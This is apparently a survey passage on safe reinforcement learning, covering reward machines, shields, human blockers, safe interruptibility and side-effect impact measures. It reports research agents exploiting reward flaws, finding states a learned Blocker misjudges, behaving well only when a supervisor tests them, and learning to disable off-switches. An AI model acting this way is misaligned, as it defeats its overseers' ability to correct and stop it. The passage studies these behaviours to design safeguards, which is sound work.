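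*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), lists "rewards with formal semantics" as a way to avoid misspecified rewards and reward hacking, in which an agent finds unintended ways to score highly. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, are more cautious. They write that reward machines do not in general solve the problem of side effects that a designer forgot to penalise. Their caution seems right, because a reward can have a precise meaning and still not capture what the designer wanted.

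### What rewards and formulas can express

Some objectives cannot be expressed with reward machines, with LTL, or with either. Theorists usually compare formalisms by which rankings of policies each can produce. The ranking has to be correct below the top policy too, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to steer the agent among imperfect ones.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms by the rankings of policies they can produce. For an LTL formula, it scores each policy by the probability that a run satisfies the formula. Reward machines can produce every ranking that ordinary Markov rewards can, and some that they cannot. Reward machines and LTL can each produce some rankings that the other cannot.

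An LTL formula is either true or false of a run. If three routes each always lead to a different outcome, no formula can rank one as good, one as better and one as best. A reward machine can give them 1, 2 and 3 points.

LTL, on the other hand, can make sharper distinctions than a reward machine can. For example, suppose three drones fly forever, and the first never crashes, the second has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step, and the third has a one-in-ten chance. The last two will both crash eventually with probability 1, so G ¬collision ranks them equally, far below the first. A reward machine cannot reproduce this ranking, because a tiny change in a policy can only make a tiny change in its expected discounted reward. For most purposes, it is probably an advantage that a reward machine cannot treat the two risky drones as equals.

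Neither formalism can express a threshold, such as "make this outcome at least 50% likely, and ignore any improvement beyond that". Both score each run separately and take the average, so a higher probability of a good run always raises the score. Probabilistic shields enforce thresholds of this kind as bounds on total risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves the related result that, except in trivial cases, no single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as a constrained reinforcement learning objective. A single reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, which always allows a gain in one to offset a loss in another.

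Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". They prove that no ordinary reward function expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment, although for any one environment a designer could work out where return is impossible and penalise entering those states. LTL cannot express modal tasks either, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run. They note that research on side effects often has aims of this kind.

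A shield's winning region is modal in the same sense, since it consists of the states from which the agent can stay safe. The formula G ¬collision does not describe what the agent could do. That information comes from the environment model used to compute the winning region. Skalse and Abate argue that writing a reward with such a model goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments, but shielding relies on a model despite this drawback.

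In these comparisons, Subramani and colleagues consider only policies based solely on the current environment state. This excludes the coffee robot's policy, although they report that many of their results extend to policies with memory. They also do not assess how hard it is to train an agent on each kind of objective.

### When the labels are wrong

Reward machines and shields both depend on the labelling function. In the coffee task, a false report of coffee moves the machine to u₁, and the robot heads to the office without coffee. A false report of a broken decoration ends the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed perfect event detectors and left noisy detectors as an open problem.

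Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, describe each detector by its sensitivity (the probability that it reports an event that occurred) and its specificity (the probability that it stays silent when the event did not occur). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a reported event is real. Suppose a coffee detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and the robot reaches coffee on 1% of steps. When the detector reports coffee, the probability that the report is correct is

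0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%.

The agent therefore keeps a probability for each machine state, in this case 84% for u₀ and 16% for u₁, and learns to act on these probabilities.

Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine. A logic-based learning program looks for a short set of rules that fits the recorded episodes. Each episode that the rules fail to explain adds a penalty, so the program can ignore an unreliable recording instead of building a complicated machine to fit it. Whenever the agent produces an episode that the current machine probably misclassifies, the program learns a new machine. The method assumes that the agent knows the detectors' error rates and whether each episode ended in success or failure.

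In grid worlds, agents trained with Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with handcrafted reward machines, even though some of the learned machines were imperfect. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) extended the method to neural networks and continuous environments. Agents trained this way again matched those with handcrafted machines, and they outperformed a recurrent neural network that learned from the history without a machine.

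Other work on reward machines addresses different kinds of uncertainty. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) models the task as a partially observable MDP, as Carr and colleagues did for shields, and shows that naive ways of handling uncertain events can fail. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), Corazza, Gavran and Neider address noise in the rewards instead of the labels. Their algorithm learns the smallest machine that fits the noisy rewards, and they prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

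Carr and colleagues' shield and Parać and colleagues' reward machine both have the agent keep track of what might be true. The shield blocks an action if it would be unsafe in at least one state the agent might be in, however unlikely that state is. An agent with a reward machine weighs the possibilities by their probabilities, so it may accept a small chance of breaking a decoration if the reward for the coffee is high enough.

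## What does a learner do when its actions are overridden?

When a post-shield replaces an action, it also changes what the agent learns from. If the delivery drone chooses "north" and the shield sends it west instead, the drone receives a reward for a move it did not choose. Shielding researchers asked whether learning still converges, while alignment researchers asked whether the agent would learn to evade the overrides. Both answers depend on which action the learning algorithm updates after an override.

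### When learning still converges

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield as part of the environment. The shield and the environment form a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and a shield state q. With a pre-shield, the product lacks the unsafe actions. With a post-shield, it still contains them, but choosing one has the same effect as choosing its replacement. The product is an ordinary MDP in both cases, so every algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges under a shield.

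The argument requires the shield to choose replacements in the same way throughout training. It may choose at random, with probabilities that depend on s, q and the agent's ranking of actions, but those probabilities must not change over time. Otherwise the same choice in the same state would have different effects early and late in training, and no single MDP could describe both. The adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues are recomputed every 1,000 episodes, so the argument doesn't apply to them until they stop changing.

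The agent must also observe q. If it saw the water tank's level but not the shield's record of when the valve last moved, "close" would seem to work sometimes and fail at other times for no reason. The agent doesn't need q if the specification restricts only individual moments and the latest label reveals the state of the abstraction. For example, a shield that keeps a drone away from fixed buildings needs only the drone's position.

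Convergence here means finding the best policy that the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the two are equally good if the filter is "perfect", meaning that it changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the winning region of the real environment. This is because the agent can carry out every safe policy, and no unsafe one, through such a filter. The proof assumes that the filter never changes, that rewards are bounded and that every episode starts in the winning region. The same filter must also stay in place after training.

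In tests on *Safety Gymnasium*, a successor to *Safety Gym*, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and by the end the filtered agents performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. A shield computed from a crude abstraction is imperfect because it also blocks some safe actions, and the agent loses whatever reward those actions would have brought.

### The reward for an action that never happened

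Suppose the drone makes a single choice between two actions. "Detour" is safe and earns 5 points. "Shortcut" would earn 8 points, but it is unsafe, so the shield always replaces it with "detour". After an override, Alshiekh and colleagues update the value of "detour" with the 5 points it earned. For "shortcut", they consider either giving it a penalty or crediting it with the same 5 points. Krasowski and colleagues also describe updating only the executed action, which leaves the value of "shortcut" unchanged.

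| Rule for the blocked action | Learned value of "shortcut" | Learned value of "detour" | Choice once the shield is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 points | −10 | 5 | Detour |
| Credit for the replacement's reward | 5 | 5 | Either |
| No update | Its starting value | 5 | Shortcut if it started above 5, otherwise detour |

All three agents are safe while the shield is on. With the credit rule, choosing "shortcut" and choosing "detour" have the same result, so training gives the agent no signal about which actions are unsafe. Its final policy may therefore contain many unsafe choices, which it will carry out if someone removes the shield.

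With no update, the outcome depends on how the algorithm fills in values it has never learned. A table that starts at zero makes "shortcut" look bad here. A neural network estimates the value from similar situations, so if flying north has led to high reward in a hundred other cells, the network may also assign it a high value in the one cell with a building to the north.

The penalty teaches the agent to avoid "shortcut", but it has to be large enough if it takes the place of the reward. If the detour lost 15 points instead of earning 5, an agent facing a penalty of 10 would score higher by continuing to choose "shortcut". Adding the penalty to the replacement's reward prevents this problem, since the agent could always have chosen the replacement and avoided the penalty. Even so, Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may contain unsafe actions, and they keep the shield on after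 training under both rules.

Krasowski and colleagues match the rule to the type of algorithm. Crediting the chosen action better suits on-policy algorithms, such as SARSA, because they learn the value of the policy they are following. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can use the executed action because they can learn from actions their own policy did not choose. Researchers have not settled on one rule. Of the 13 general-purpose methods in the survey that replace or project actions and use one of these rules, six add a penalty, five credit the chosen action and two update only the executed action.

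### Trial without Error

A shield needs a specification and a model. Where nobody has written them, a person can do the blocking instead. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games, in which they defined certain events as catastrophes:

- in *Pong*, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen;
- in *Space Invaders*, shooting one's own defensive barriers;
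- in *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level.

For the first 4.5 hours, a human overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block in doubtful cases, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless override. The agent then ran under the Blocker for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

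Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties but were free to carry out the catastrophic actions once the human phase was over. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by causing a catastrophe. The catastrophes became rare but never stopped. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the blocked *Pong* agent still attempted one:

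| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The main cause was therefore repeated forgetting, not random choice. When the agent no longer experienced penalties, further training overwrote what it had learned from them, and the probability of a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. This is direct evidence that a penalised agent can become unsafe again after its overseer leaves, at least if it keeps learning.

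### How the Blocker failed

An early version of the *Road Runner* Blocker worked well for most of the training run. The game has a known loophole in which a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few similar images to recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

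The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. Even so, an agent that explores at random and keeps doing whatever earns reward is, in effect, searching for inputs that the Blocker misclassifies. By contrast, the *Pong* Blocker, which had a much simpler rule to learn, stopped every catastrophe even when the researchers attached it to an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

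The cost of human labour was a more general obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For *Pong* this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The figure is low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once it has learned to avoid them, it attempts one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. So the fewer catastrophes an agent attempts, the longer it takes to train a Blocker for it. The estimate for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from, was at least a year of watching.

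All the chosen catastrophes were also "locally avoidable", meaning that an overseer could prevent them at the last moment. Losing a point in *Pong* is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would have to play well to recognise it.

### Learning as if nobody would intervene

Saunders and colleagues wanted the agent to learn from interventions, but Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted to keep interventions from affecting what it learns. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Trying to carry a box is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner still wants the boxes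 brought in and never meant the shutdowns to discourage the robot from fetching them. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy and not as an event in the environment. The probability that the agent executes action a in state s becomes

θₜ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ · I(s)) · π(a | s),

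where π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy forced on it. I(s) is the probability with which a built-in rule calls for an interruption in s, for example because an operator has sent a stop signal. θₜ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect at time t, and it has to approach 1. Both are part of the agent's design, and neither describes how often people press the button.

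This formula can be applied to any policy, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that applying it may change what the agent learns. An agent is safely interruptible if the interruptions do not change what it learns. More exactly, for any I and π_INT, there must be some schedule for θₜ under which the agent's own policy becomes asymptotically optimal for a world without further interruptions.

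Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property. Its update uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. If the robot steps outside and someone shuts it down, the shutdown lowers only the value of shutting down. SARSA's update uses the action that actually comes next, so the shutdown also lowers the value of going outside. In one of their examples, the best uninterrupted policy is worth 2 points but passes through a state where interruptions happen at least half the time, which lowers its value to 1.75 or less. SARSA instead learns a policy worth 1.8 that avoids the state. SARSA gains the property if its update after an interruption uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

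The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action, including in states where people interrupt it, so the interruptions must sometimes fail. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is θₜ = 1 − 1/ln t, under which interruptions still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. That may be acceptable if the robot only gets wet, but the method can't be the only protection against a fatal action.

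Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible.

### Which algorithms respond to overrides

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduces a set of small test environments, including one with an off-switch that the agent can disable. The paper attributes the difference between Q-learning and SARSA in that environment to off-policy versus on-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction does not correctly explain it.

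A Modified-Action MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. A simple example is a shield that rules out some actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the definition also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

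On an ordinary MDP, the standard learning objectives all lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that they come apart when something modifies the actions:

| Objective | Example | Overrides at the current step | Overrides at later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total reward directly | Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep the best | Takes them into account | Takes them into account |
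| Value of the best next action | Q-learning | Ignores them | Ignores them |
| Value of a next action drawn from the agent's own policy | "Virtual" SARSA | Ignores them | Ignores them |
| Value of the next action executed | "Empirical" SARSA | Ignores them | Takes them into account |

Q-learning's equation contains the rewards, the transitions and a maximum over next actions. It doesn't contain P_A, which describes how actions are modified, so its solution is the same as if no actions were modified. Virtual SARSA is on-policy and learns the same policy. Empirical SARSA may have no solution, but it converges if one exists.

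An agent that takes overrides into account has two ways to avoid them. It can steer towards states where overrides are less likely, for example by disabling an off-switch. It can also change its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by behaving well when the supervisor is testing it. Direct reward maximisation gives the agent an incentive to do both, while empirical SARSA gives it an incentive to do only the first.

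Langlois and Everitt tested this in an environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 points | 1 point |
| Reality | 2 points | 3 points |

If the agent picks reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs:

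- Q-learning and virtual SARSA chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor caught them every time.
- Empirical SARSA chose the simulation, where nobody would stop it, and exploited the flaw for 1 point.
- Evolution strategies completed the task honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for 3 points.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA are the most desirable here, despite their low scores, because they show the supervisor the flaw in the reward.

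Ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In another environment, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. The algorithms tested do not distinguish these random actions from a supervisor's overrides. Q-learning and virtual SARSA agents left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky, while agents trained with empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

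The formal claims about incentives rest on causal diagrams. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-authored, later redrew one of them. The original could be read as showing that the agent observes how its action will be modified before choosing it. Kenton and colleagues also warn that incentives can be reliably read from such diagrams only under extra assumptions. The equations and experiments do not depend on the diagrams, so the differences between the algorithms still hold.

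### What the two fields add to each other

Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning learns to avoid drinking in the whisky problem if it updates the action it chose instead of the one it executed. Shielding uses the same credit rule. Crediting the chosen action makes the override part of the environment, as the product MDP does, while updating only the executed action leaves the override out. The convergence proofs in the two fields therefore concern different learners, one that learns how the shield behaves and one that learns as if there were no shield.

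By the same reasoning, an agent using Q-learning with the credit rule would have an incentive to disable the off-switch. Shielding theory barely addresses this because it assumes that the agent cannot affect how the shield works. If that is true, learning about the shield is harmless, and the agent only finds good routes through the permitted actions. But suppose the drone's position sensor misreads near a metal mast, and the shield therefore permits the shortcut there. An agent that learns from the product of environment and shield will tend to fly past the mast if the shortcut increases its reward. It needs no concept of a shield to do so, just as the *Road Runner* agent needed no concept of a Blocker. Shield designers should therefore check which of the shield's inputs the agent can influence.

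Updating only executed actions does not fully solve the problem under an absolute shield. The theorems for Q-learning and virtual SARSA assume that the agent executes every action in every state repeatedly, which the shield prevents. The agent's estimate for "shortcut" would never change from its initial value. If the overrides sometimes failed, as Orseau and Armstrong require, the agent would learn that the shortcut earns 8 points and would prefer it. It would not resist the shield, but it would keep choosing "shortcut" and would fly it if someone removed the shield. Making an agent indifferent to overrides is a different goal from making it safe without them, and a rule that helps with one can hinder the other.

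A computed shield has several advantages over a learned blocker. Its answer is proven for every state in its model, so even an agent that explores for 16 million frames cannot find a state there that the shield misjudges. The backward computation also handles catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, which Saunders and colleagues had to leave out. The computation needed to build the shield does not increase as the agent becomes more careful.

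However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the Blocker worked from images, whereas the *Seaquest* shield got its labels from the simulator. If a neural network had to supply those labels, the agent could search for the network's mistakes too. The Blocker also needed no model of the game, only examples of actions a person would stop.

### Handing back control

A supervised agent may depend on its supervisor, which can be tested by withdrawing the help for a while. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into the training of a real robot arm. A scheduling program gives control of the arm to either the learning policy or one of two automated helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other runs a scripted plan. At regular intervals, the program gives the policy a period without help. It lengthens these periods if the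 policy makes enough progress several times in a row, and shortens them if the policy strays too far or a safety stop occurs.

The arm learned five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. It succeeded 89.67% of the time on average, compared with 83.67% for the best earlier methods. The human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% for the earlier method on which the system builds, which relies on a human operator to make the corrections. The learning algorithm is off-policy and trains on the actions the helpers executed. Lin and colleagues also describe an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, much like the penalty in *Trial without Error*.

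These interventions mostly served to make learning faster, so the results are better evidence of competence than of safety. Testing a learner without help also carries the risk that the help was there to prevent. Lin and colleagues kept a person ready to take over throughout, and a failed attempt at folding a towel does little damage. For a drone flying among buildings, the same test would need a simulator or a second shield that steps in later than the first.

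## Can "cause no side effects" be written as a specification?

Every shield and overseer described so far guards against a harm specified in advance, but no one can list every possible harm, as with the vases in Amodei and colleagues' office. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) relates this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

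One remedy is to penalise any difference between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues called this "very naive", because the agent would also resist changes made by nature and by other people. Some tasks also require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent can cross a room without breaking a vase but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Alignment researchers therefore developed impact measures, which are meant to penalise the agent only for changes that it causes and that matter.

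### How impact measures work

With an impact measure, the agent receives at each step

r − β · d(s; b),

where r is the task reward, s is the state it has reached, and b is a baseline state to compare with. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Several measures use reachability. R(x; y) is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from state x to state y. (A discounted version also counts how long this takes.) Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices of d:

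- **Unreachability:** 1 − R(s; b). The agent pays if it can no longer get to the baseline state.
- **Relative reachability:** the average, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0). The agent pays for every state that it could have reached from the baseline and now cannot.
- **Attainable utility:** the average, over a set of reward functions, of |V(b) − V(s)|, where V is the most reward of that kind the agent could collect from a state.

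The difference between the first two shows up in a simplified version of one of their test grids, where a robot can push a box but not pull it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | empty | robot | wall | wall |
| **B** | empty | box | empty | empty |
| **C** | wall | empty | empty | goal |

The shortest route takes four moves. The robot steps down, which pushes the box into C2, and walks around it to the goal. C2 is a corner, so the box stays there forever. On the other route, which takes six moves, the robot goes left and down, then pushes the box right into B3, where it can still be moved.

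A state consists of the positions of the robot and the box, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 states. The robot can reach 48 of them from the start. After pushing the box into the corner, it can reach only 8, one for each cell not occupied by the box. After pushing the box right, it can reach 37. From there it can push the box back to B2, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box and cannot restore the starting state.

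Unreachability is therefore 1 after either push, so the robot has no reason to take the longer route. Relative reachability is 40/72 ≈ 0.56 for the push into the corner and 11/72 ≈ 0.15 for the push to the right. Suppose the robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 point for each move and none for waiting, and is penalized once for each push. The longer route loses two more points, so the robot prefers it if β is above about 5. It gives up on the goal only if β exceeds 288.

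Krakovna and colleagues got the same result in their experiments. They tried eight values of β for each measure and kept the best. In the box test, agents penalised for unreachability still pushed the box into the corner, while agents penalised using either of the other measures almost always took the safe route.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) developed the attainable utility measure into a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). They reason that designers can correct a bad reward function once they see its effects, unless the agent has already destroyed something it needs to earn the corrected reward. Nobody knows the correct reward in advance, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue many different aims. Breaking a vase, for example, hinders every aim that involves vases.

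The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. The penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the most auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect after the action. AUP divides this by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. In grid worlds, five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects that none of them described. The penalty weight, λ, matters more. Finishing the task ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for finishing was λ. With a task reward of 1, the agent never finished if λ was above 1.

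Turner and colleagues ran five tests, each for a different thing the agent should not do: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
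| AUP, compared with never having acted | Vase |
| AUP, penalising only losses of ability | Off-switch |
| AUP, learned without a model | Off-switch |
| AUP, full version | None |

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the auxiliary reward an agent can collect. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch, because an agent that avoids being switched off can collect more auxiliary reward than one that accepts it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also penalises the agent for improvements that people would welcome.

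### Compared with what?

Most of the other failures in the table come from the baseline. An agent compared with the starting state is penalized for changes it did not cause, so it tries to prevent them. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible.

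The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent must rescue a vase from the belt before it falls off and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to undo the deviation.

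The full version of AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing it. But comparing over one step misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, since the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1 point, even though the agent would lose nearly all of the 250 if it were switched off. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating several further steps of inaction after each option.

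Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a case that this does not fix. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by closing the door. They recommend going back to the inaction baseline and designing the task reward so that the agent gains nothing by undoing the task, for example by rewarding every moment that the vase is off the belt.

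"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

### Future tasks

The 2020 paper also gives a reason to care about side effects at all: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. The agent receives an extra reward for the tasks it could still do, which at the end of the current task is

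β · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is close to 1 if the agent can complete task i quickly from state s and 0 if it cannot complete it at all. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all tasks are equally likely. In the box grid, the robot could still complete 8 of the 72 tasks after pushing the box into the corner and 37 after pushing it to the right.

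On its own, this reward would again make the agent take the sushi, since future tasks might involve sushi, so Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. In deterministic environments, Vᵢ(s) becomes the smaller of the two agents' values, so the real agent gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in these environments, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

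Their experiments counted harmful events per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Boxes stuck, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

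In a larger puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the neural network agent left about one box stuck. Impact measures have also been used outside such tiny worlds. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues reports that a later form of AUP, using a single auxiliary reward, worked well in *SafeLife*, a more complicated environment.

### What formal languages can say

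A named side effect is an ordinary safety property, and planning researchers treat it as one. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) lets the designer give a formula that must stay false throughout a plan. The program learns which states make a violation unavoidable, much as a shield's backward computation identifies them.

"The starting state stays reachable" is one of the modal requirements that LTL cannot express, because it concerns what the agent could do. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the whole tree of possible futures. It adds A for "on every path" and E for "on some path", so the requirement becomes

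AG EF start,

or "at every point on every path, some path leads back to the start". Krakovna and colleagues do not express it this way, so the translation is an inference from their definitions.

A shield could enforce this formula. The liveness-preserving shields of Georgescu and colleagues keep every recurring goal reachable, and "be at the start" could be one of those goals. But in the box grid, the shield would have to block both pushes, so the robot would never get out. The shield would also block making the omelette, for the same reason.

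A narrower formula works better. If B4 is the box's storage place, AG EF (box in B4) forbids the push into the corner and allows the push to the right. It also forbids pushing the box back to B2 from the other side, because the robot could then never get it to B4. The designer no longer has to list ways of losing the box but must know that storing it matters.

Neither formula distinguishes the agent's effects from anyone else's. A shield that had to keep the sushi available would make the agent take it off the belt, as the starting-state baseline did. A specification that excuses the agent from effects it didn't cause has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which involves at least two runs.

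Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and each run either belongs to it or does not. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, as *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) defines it, so it can say how runs must relate to one another. HyperLTL extends LTL with variables for runs, written π and π′, and with the quantifiers "for all runs" (∀) and "for some run" (∃). For a system whose runs include some in which the agent is idle, one could write

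∀π ∀π′: (G idle(π′) ∧ G same-events(π, π′)) → G(broken(π) → broken(π′)).

This means that if the agent does nothing in π′ and outside events are the same in both runs, the vase is broken in π only if it is also broken in π′. To forbid side effects in general, a designer could require every proposition outside the task to have the same value in both runs. This is probably as close as a formula can get to "cause no side effects", but it is far too strict because it would forbid moving a chair. The link between side effects and hyperproperties is again an inference from the definitions.

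The condition about outside events matters in practice. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person enters the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person knocks it over, and should not break the vase itself otherwise. This requires comparing the agent with an idle agent in the same circumstances, because an average over both possibilities doesn't distinguish them. They write that it is unclear how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

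A shield observes only one run, but it could use its model to simulate the idle run in parallel. The hyperproperty would then become an ordinary safety property over pairs of states, and the backward computation would apply. The box grid would need up to 72² = 5,184 pairs instead of 72 states. The shield would also have to observe the outside events, and those events must not depend on the agent's actions. If the person comes in because the agent made a noise, the person would not have come in during the idle run.

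Existing tools for hyperproperties serve other purposes. *HypRL* (2025) trains reinforcement learning agents on HyperLTL formulas evaluated on finite runs. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) uses a formal theory of causation to identify what caused a violation. A designer would need to know this before attributing a side effect, such as a broken vase, to the agent.

### Leaving other people's options open

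The measures above protect the agent's own abilities. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, show why this can fail: a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter people cannot. They study planning, in which a program knows exactly what each action does and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. They define three kinds of side effect:

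- A fluent side effect is a change to a fact that the goal did not mention.
- A goal side effect makes another agent's goal unreachable.
- A policy side effect stops another agent's existing plan from working, even if it could reach its goal another way.

In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, but animals cannot cross oil. The direct route blocks access to all three. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a better plan uses this cleaning to keep the tree and the fountain reachable.

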